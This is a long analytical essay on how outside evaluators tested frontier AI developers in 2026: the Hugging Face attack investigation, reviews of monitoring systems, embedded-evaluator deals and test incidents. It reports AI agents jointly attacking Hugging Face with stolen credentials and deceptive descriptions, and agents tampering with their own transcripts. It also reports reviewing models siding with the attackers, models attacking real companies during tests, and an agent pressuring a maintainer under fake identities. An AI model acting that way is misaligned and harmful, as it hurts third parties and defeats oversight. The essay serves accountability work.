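The report is strongest on what the agents did. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 full transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, although they had captured only a little over 90% of it because pieces of transcripts were missing. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators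 saw no sign that it had. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. An evaluator working from outside the company probably could not have established the scale of the collaboration.

The report is much weaker on why the agents behaved as they did. About 95% of the attackers ran on the research model, which the investigators couldn't query, so they couldn't give it the same task with one instruction changed, or without the message board, to see whether it would still attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. One researcher suggested the agents might have followed each other's requests because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. That could be an important part of the explanation, but testing it was outside the investigation's scope.

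The second weakness is that the investigators couldn't read most of the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as saying that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

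Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The first reviewing agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second one to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the plan. About 5% of the attackers were also running on Sol. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

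These errors could bias the conclusions in either direction. Wijk and colleagues worry that Sol's summaries made the agents' motives look too innocent, but also that they exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The basic finding that many agents attacked Hugging Face together doesn't depend on such details. Estimates that rely on AI classification deserve more caution, such as the estimate that about 60% of board messages concerned the attack at its height.

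The investigators' negative findings need the most caution. An automated search found that agents had tampered with parts of at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The search missed some cases the investigators already knew about, including tampering by the agent that had started the main board, so the true number is probably higher. All the tampering they saw was small and obvious. They found no sign that agents had successfully deleted records afterwards, but said they couldn't rule it out.

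OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The private report contained over 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also gave feedback on structure, emphasis and tone, which led to edits. In return, the public report could open with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

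LessWrong readers harshly criticized these terms in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One argued that the report wasn't independent in any sense, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse the evaluators access next time. Another said the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. A third pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data.

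The concern about future access is well founded. The investigators wrote that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI's control over the scope is a reason to draw no conclusions about what lay outside it, but little reason to doubt the report's account of the attack, which was embarrassing to OpenAI and rested on far more evidence than outsiders normally see.

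### OpenAI's monitoring system

METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents that summer, from 21 July to 11 August. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, each organisation sent one researcher, who could see OpenAI's internal code and documents and speak to some of its technical staff. OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building.

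The evaluators had deep access, but very little of what they produced is public. OpenAI got a 61-page report. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions.

There are good reasons to keep most of the 61 pages private, since a detailed description of how to get past a monitoring system would help attackers, and perhaps a future model that came across it. Hiding whether anything important is missing is much harder to justify. A sentence like the one at the top of the Hugging Face report would give an attacker almost no useful information, but a verifier could use it to judge whether the summary is roughly complete. OpenAI accepted such a sentence in August for a far more public embarrassment, so it isn't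 clear why the monitoring review needed stricter terms.

Without that sentence, a verifier can rely on the summary only for what it includes, and can't conclude that the published weaknesses were the worst ones or that the rest of the system did well. The evaluators' sensitivity may have been high, but nobody outside the arrangement can estimate the disclosure probability.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified the fixes. The claim is therefore first-party evidence, though readers could think the evaluators had confirmed it because it appears alongside their review. Confirming it would mean repeating the original attacks on the patched system and trying variations, since a fix for one attack may not stop similar ones, as UK AISI warned about Sol.

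The evaluators also assessed the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the review. By the time the summary appeared, the version it described was at least three months old. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI credited the findings with helping it strengthen its safeguards. That may well be true, and the review would then have been useful to OpenAI even if outsiders learned little from it. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations, and the agreements of autumn 2026 would soon test that expectation.

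### The four engagements compared

METR was involved in all four engagements, so its general ties to developers are relevant to each one. The table's last row lists who did the work and any relevant interest they declared, but not their past or future employers.

| | Frontier Risk Report | Monitoring review at Anthropic | Hugging Face investigation | Monitoring review at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
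| Who paid | No payment from the companies | No payment from Anthropic | No payment from OpenAI; about $400,000 in free API credits | METR's policy is to take no payment for risk assessments |
| Who chose the evaluator | Four companies agreed to take part and could leave silently | An Anthropic employee initiated the review | OpenAI asked METR and Redwood | OpenAI agreed to host METR and Redwood |
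| Scope and access | Internal models, chains of thought and questionnaire answers | Part of the monitoring and security systems, for three weeks | Seven agreed questions and dates set by OpenAI; six days on site; no use of the main model | Code, documents and some staff, for three weeks under escort |
| Who controlled publication | Companies could redact their non-public information but not approve the report | METR published its findings, with sensitive details redacted | OpenAI could redact; evaluators could say whether anything important was missing | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact, and evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions |
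| Staff | METR, which said its need for good relationships affected its choices | One METR employee | Two METR employees and one from Redwood, who said concern about future access affected their choices | One researcher each from METR and Redwood |

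## The embedded assessments agreed in autumn 2026

Before METR and Redwood published their restricted summary of OpenAI's monitoring system in October, OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly promised outside evaluators much more access than that review involved.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He wanted every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reports. The evaluators would report incidents, assess the alignment of the company's models and check that the company kept its safety commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day.

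Six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. It added that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

The embedded assessments differ from the earlier engagements in more than the amount of access. An employee is still there when a project ends, and hears about problems that nobody thought to include in its scope. Evaluators with a similar position could ask about those problems too. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and seven agreed questions.

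However, the phrase leaves unclear which employee the evaluator should resemble. A safety researcher and an accountant at the same company can see very different information, and neither sees all of it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Less than three weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, OpenAI said on 1 October that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, and that the violations included work with an outside evaluator.

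Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

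OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, which doesn't describe the breach.

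An outsider can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have good grounds for the dismissals that it can't disclose for legal or privacy reasons, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. Either way, the dismissals could weaken outside evaluations, because employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to share will probably tell evaluators less, and evaluators will then miss more.

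*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the letter, which asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning its pledge on embedded evaluators. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

### The four agreements of 16 November

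On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the agreements partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge.

The table combines OpenAI's announcement, as ITPro and thezvi quote it, with Apollo's terms and those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds some details on Apollo. A dash means these accounts give no detail, though the contract may cover the point.

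| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs; alignment |
| Length | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
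| Staff | Six | — | Members of its team, on site | Interpretability researchers |
| Access | Selected models and training checkpoints, code, training data, monitoring systems, approved employees | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests; past transcripts; safety documents | Model internals |
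| Payment | — | METR's policy is to take none | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
| Approval of staff | — | — | OpenAI must approve each person | — |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | — | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information | — |
| Escalation | — | — | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee; Transluce can also go to the committee directly | — |
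| Publication | Two reports | — | Its own report, on released models only; full version to the board committee | Findings as the work progresses |

Apollo's assessment is the most ambitious. It will test four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developers' intentions:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for it.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
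3. Models have not attempted it in internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without leaving visible reasoning, a search of internal records that found no attempts would be much weaker evidence. A verifier shouldn't count support for each claim as a separate reason for confidence.

METR's agreement covers one run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. This at least gives METR evidence from training, which OpenAI had excluded from the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader, general survey of misalignment. The two organisations have agreed in principle on another,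 wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

Goodfire's role is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it fits the Frontier Model Forum's third function of outside assessment, which is to supplement the developer's staff. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer suggests some independence, but Goodfire isn't an ideal judge of OpenAI when OpenAI might still want to buy it.

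Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests are good enough to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. The answer matters to anyone who relies on OpenAI's system cards. After the pilot, OpenAI and Transluce intend to run an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would have wider access and receive information on how test results affect release decisions.

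### The ban on results from internal-only models

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about such models. Its unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The same test will therefore be worth much more to the committee than to the public. The committee should see anything that Transluce finds in the internal-only model, but the public will see none of those findings, so a clean public report is no evidence about that model. Readers could easily miss this if a headline says that Transluce examined OpenAI's unreleased models and published nothing alarming.

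A developer may reasonably want to keep an unfinished product secret from its competitors, but OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Under a ban like this, an evaluator who had found the danger beforehand could have warned only OpenAI and its board. The ban would be much less harmful if the board acted on such warnings, though outsiders could not check whether it had.

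Transluce's announcement also leaves open what happens to the ban if OpenAI later releases the model. Ending it then would make sense, perhaps after a short delay.

### When employees tell evaluators something

Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal company attestation. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

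Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks during training. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's logs. If it found the gap, it could report it based on the logs, subject to redaction. If the logs were missing or outside its agreed access, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation.

Such a rule is reasonable because employees misremember things, and one engineer may know only part of the story. An attestation also gives the verifier better evidence than an anonymous remark, because OpenAI has put its name to a specific fact and would be embarrassed if it proved false.

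The drawback is that OpenAI learns what someone told Apollo. Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). With so few possible sources, OpenAI could often guess who had spoken. Six weeks after the dismissals, an employee with awkward information might well keep it to themselves.

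A refusal to attest can also be informative, much like knowing that a developer ran a test without seeing the result, though a developer that refuses to attest may simply not know the answer. How much readers can learn will depend on how precisely Apollo is allowed to describe the question OpenAI declined to answer. A report that OpenAI declined to confirm that its monitors ran throughout training would tell readers much more than a report that it declined one attestation.

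### What the right to report redactions is worth

Apollo and Transluce can tell readers whether OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals mattered. Evaluators had no right to disclose redactions in the summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring.

The earlier worked example shows how much the right to report redactions can strengthen a clean report as evidence. Suppose an embedded evaluator has the same 80% sensitivity and 5% false-positive rate as the internal red team in that example, and OpenAI would remove half of its adverse findings. Without that right, the evaluator's clean report is no stronger evidence than the internal team's, and lowers the probability of a problem only from 20% to 13%.

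If the evaluator always warns readers when a removal affected its conclusions, a clean report without a warning means that the evaluator found nothing, and the probability falls to 5%. OpenAI would still remove as many findings, but it could no longer make the result look clean by doing so.

A clean report with a warning is harder to interpret, because developers also remove important material for innocent reasons. If they did so in 30% of the cases where the evaluator had found no problem, a warning would raise the probability that the evaluator had found one from 20% to about 27%. So the verifier should be a little more worried and ask what kind of material is missing, but shouldn't treat the warning as an adverse report.

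These figures assume that evaluators always use their right to warn readers about relevant removals. METR has said that concern for its relationships with developers affected which redactions it contested in the Frontier Risk Report. If an evaluator warned readers about only half of the relevant removals, a clean report without a warning would leave the probability at about 9%.

Reports of refused access instead help the verifier estimate sensitivity. If Transluce reported that OpenAI had withheld some tests, and the verifier concluded that Transluce's chance of finding a problem was 50% instead of 80%, a clean report would leave the probability of a problem at about 12%, even if Transluce disclosed every important redaction. The verifier would at least know to make that adjustment. Neither right helps with material that the evaluator never requests because it doesn't know the material exists.

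### How far the agreements fall short of the pledge

Transluce wrote that its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. This fits the passages thezvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement, in which OpenAI promises Apollo and Transluce, but not METR, access to researchers "who can provide context".

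Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers and had no Slack. The messages would be valuable because people write them without an evaluator in mind. They could show, for example, that a team had doubts about a test reported confidently in the finished documents. Because the messages also contain personal matters and trade secrets, a developer has reason to hesitate to share them. Limiting searches to certain projects and dates would address much of that concern.

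Thezvi's criticism is probably the most serious. He points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first task on Amodei's list for embedded evaluators. Apollo might find that a model behaved well in every record it examined even though OpenAI had broken its own rules on who must approve a release, because Apollo's agreed claims don't require it to look for such breaches.

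Another gap is that no agreement provides for a general review of incidents, although Apollo's work on internal use may turn up some. According to thezvi, METR had asked to analyse incidents inside OpenAI, giving Hugging Face as an example. California sued OpenAI in the week of ITPro's article on the agreements, which reports that the state alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalled that during his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. All three dismissed researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from that pledge.

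Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, object to the general approach. They worry that if embedded work on developers' terms becomes normal, independent evaluation will mainly serve developers. More access wouldn't remove that worry as long as the developer decides what the evaluator investigates.

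OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

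Standards are lacking, as Anthropic had also said in September, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its own chief executive had promised. Developers could already have followed the proposals METR published on 14 October, which included private interviews with staff. Anthropic announced much broader terms the next day.

Ahmad's point deserves more weight. Narrow access can still be deep, and METR may learn more from the records of one large training run than a visitor with building access and a general brief would learn in a month. Nathan Calvin called METR's scope extremely narrow but also thought the agreements were a reasonable first step. A verifier can take the results seriously on the questions they cover, as long as nobody presents them as a judgement on OpenAI's safety as a whole.

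### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work of testing and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The arrangement isn't exclusive, and Accenture will take on similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

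Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, which makes the work second-party evaluation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants the funding to come from pooled or government sources in the long term. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. One was that an evaluator have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture would have trouble meeting this condition because it already does other business with Anthropic.

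Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much closer to the September pledge. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, whereas OpenAI limits Apollo to approved staff.

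Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material. Accounts differ slightly on how customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are treated. CNA reports that METR can't see them, while UA.News reports that Anthropic may remove them from a report. The difference matters because METR can judge whether a redaction was justified only if it has seen the material.

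METR is alone at the top of three planned tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
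- In the third, they have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the second.

Anthropic says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. A verifier who reads that an "embedded evaluator" reviewed an Anthropic model should ask what access and publication rights that evaluator had. A clean report from an evaluator with limited publication rights could mean only that Anthropic didn't approve a worse one.

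These terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. In the week of the October announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In a later Reuters report carried by CNA, a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had recently become more open in its negotiations. Another source said the difficulty was that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be important evidence about risk.

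### A heavily redacted report

METR had that difficulty in a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August, METR examined internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

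METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

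Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. The argument is plausible, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial interests, as McCandlish acknowledged.

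METR published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public risk report understated the acceleration overall.

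Here a verifier can use the warning about redactions mostly to decide how far to rely on METR's judgement. The main conclusions became public, so there is less reason to suspect a hidden adverse finding than in the worked example. But a verifier who wants to know whether the true figure is nearer 1.1 or 2.9 can't weigh the best evidence, and METR's readers inside Anthropic were uncertain how to interpret it. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace in the following weeks, including where the company stood against its safety policy. That analysis would be first-party evidence, and Anthropic would again decide how much of the underlying data to release.

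## When the evaluators were wrong

Developers' control over access and publication is one reason to doubt an outside test result. Another is that evaluators make mistakes, even when no one pressures them. In 2026 outside testers accidentally let models attack real companies, and two of the best-known benchmarks turned out to contain many faulty problems. A verifier can learn a good deal about an evaluator from such errors, particularly from who noticed them and how long that took.

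### The tests that Irregular ran

Irregular tests models' hacking abilities for several developers before release. It has roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a simulated company's network and find a hidden piece of information. In spring 2026, some of these networks had a live internet connection, although the models' instructions stated that there was none.

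Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found the fault. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the worst case, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

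Irregular hadn't noticed the open connection. It heard about the break-ins from Anthropic on 27 July, about three months after the earliest incident, in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

Irregular then told its other affected clients, and OpenAI (2026) dates its own notification to 29 July. The four developers went public at very different speeds:

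| Developer | How it found out | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | Early August |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | 18 September |

Google's Gemini had broken into three company systems in May. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular confirmed all four companies' cases were part of the same issue. She argues that one misconfigured test environment is a problem of managing a supplier, whereas four companies losing control of four models would mostly show what models can do.

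She is right about the cause, and a verifier who counted the four disclosures as four independent warnings would be overcounting. But the models behaved differently once the evidence showed that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, so this is at most a hint that newer models behave better.

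### What Irregular says

Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers invented a company name for one exercise and missed that it matched a real domain. In a small number of runs, models targeted the real site. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. It also says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. It doesn't blame the deadline for the error, but that schedule leaves little time to read transcripts.

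The two companies' accounts don't quite match. Irregular writes that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes three, and the name clash explains only one of them. The difference matters because a badly chosen name is easy to fix, whereas finding open connections in three exercises suggests that nobody routinely checked for them. Irregular may mean that one underlying fault caused the problem in all three.

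Irregular has also been slow to say how far the problem went. On 7 August it declined to tell a reporter whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Its post-mortem, published a week later, did not give the total number of incidents. Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) relays criticism from Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who called the post-mortem heavy on "marketing spin".

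The post now states that Irregular timed it to follow public comments from all relevant customers. Google confirmed its case five weeks after the post appeared, so either Irregular added that line later or it didn't count Google among those customers. Irregular's silence was understandable, because an evaluator that names a client before the client is ready will probably lose that client. But a verifier who asked Irregular in August how reliable its tests were would have got an answer that depended on its clients' publicity plans.

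### What would have caught it

Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have tested every route to the internet before the runs began, watched the logs live, and read transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the test network is among the easiest checks to run. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that preventing internet access was a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular has since cut off the internet entirely for the models it tests, according to Semafor's unnamed source.

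The unread transcripts are more worrying than the open connection. In four runs Claude wrote in its own reasoning that the target was real, and for months neither company noticed. Irregular's explanation is reasonable. A hacking test consists of suspicious behaviour, so ordinary monitoring tools raise alarms about nearly everything the model is supposed to do. But this also makes any other misbehaviour in those logs hard to notice. If the testers missed an attack on a real company, the lack of reports of subtler problems is weak evidence that there were none.

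The effect on the scores is probably small, because six runs out of 141,006 can't move an average much. Runs in which a model used the connection without attacking anyone could matter more, for instance if the model looked up a technique it was supposed to work out for itself. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular mentions recalculating any scores.

### UK AISI leaves the internet on

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks in late July. The institute wanted to know what the models could do for a capable attacker, so it deliberately gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise that involved real people, organisations or online services. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

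In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. The count of 19 overstates how widespread the behaviour was, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and the institute stopped everything within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody had set up monitoring for the exercise itself. UK AISI accepts that purpose-built monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

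Reconsidering the plan might have prevented it. The runs began four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. On the day of that disclosure, UK AISI published a post reporting that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the exercise's intended scope. UK AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. OpenAI notes that the prompt named several systems as off limits but set no rules for using the internet. Someone could have caught both problems by attempting the exercise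 as written before giving it to a model.

UK AISI published its account by 4 August, about ten days after the runs started. In October it followed up with posts on its security changes and on why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. It also planned an outside review by METR, as Anthropic did for the Irregular incidents. METR's expertise makes it a sensible choice, but UK AISI helps fund it, so readers of the review would want to know who set its scope and who could edit it.

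### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

Some errors do less visible damage. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. People use it to judge how quickly models are improving, which affects how soon they expect dangerous abilities, even though it isn't a safety test.

OpenAI had paid for the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of them, with solutions. Epoch disclosed this only on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. No earlier model had scored above 2%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had promised not to train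 on the problems, but only verbally.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 and got about 10%. OpenAI could have got its higher score without cheating, because it had tested an earlier version of the model, probably with much more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems. Its December chart also included a lower result, close to Epoch's, for a run with less computing power. The same differences in version and elicitation separate internal and external results on newer models. Still, nobody outside the two organisations could rule out that access to the solutions had helped, because the only safeguard was a promise.

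Epoch has since arranged a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI doesn't receive, and it now states OpenAI's funding and access alongside the benchmark. If every benchmark had been required to name its funders and everyone who can see the answers, the conflict would have been public on the first day instead of six weeks later.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

FrontierMath's larger flaw took much longer to surface. In June 2026, Epoch published a new version, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, to correct errors in 42% of all the problems. This was about 19 months after the first release and 11 months after Epoch added Tier 4, the hardest group of problems.

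Errors in an answer key usually make models look less capable than they are, because the marker rejects correct answers. If all of these errors had done that, a model that solved every problem would have scored 58%. The true effect was presumably smaller, since some faults, such as loose wording, don't necessarily change the answer. But underestimating a model is the more serious mistake when a test is used to check that it lacks a dangerous ability, because a model that has the ability may seem safe.

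The obvious way to check an answer key is to have a second expert solve each problem without seeing the official answer, but this is hard to arrange when only a handful of people can solve the problem at all. Now that models have improved, a mathematician can instead review only the problems where several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the official one, which takes less expert time. Wrong official answers can also help detect leaks, because a model that reproduces one has either made the same mistake as the problem's author or been exposed to the answer before.

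### When OpenAI audited the coding tests

With SWE-bench Verified, the developer, OpenAI, checked the outsiders' work. The benchmark consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and a solution passes if it satisfies a set of automatic tests. Academic researchers built the original collection, but OpenAI had helped shape the benchmark in 2024 by paying programmers to screen the tasks and select the 500 that seemed fair.

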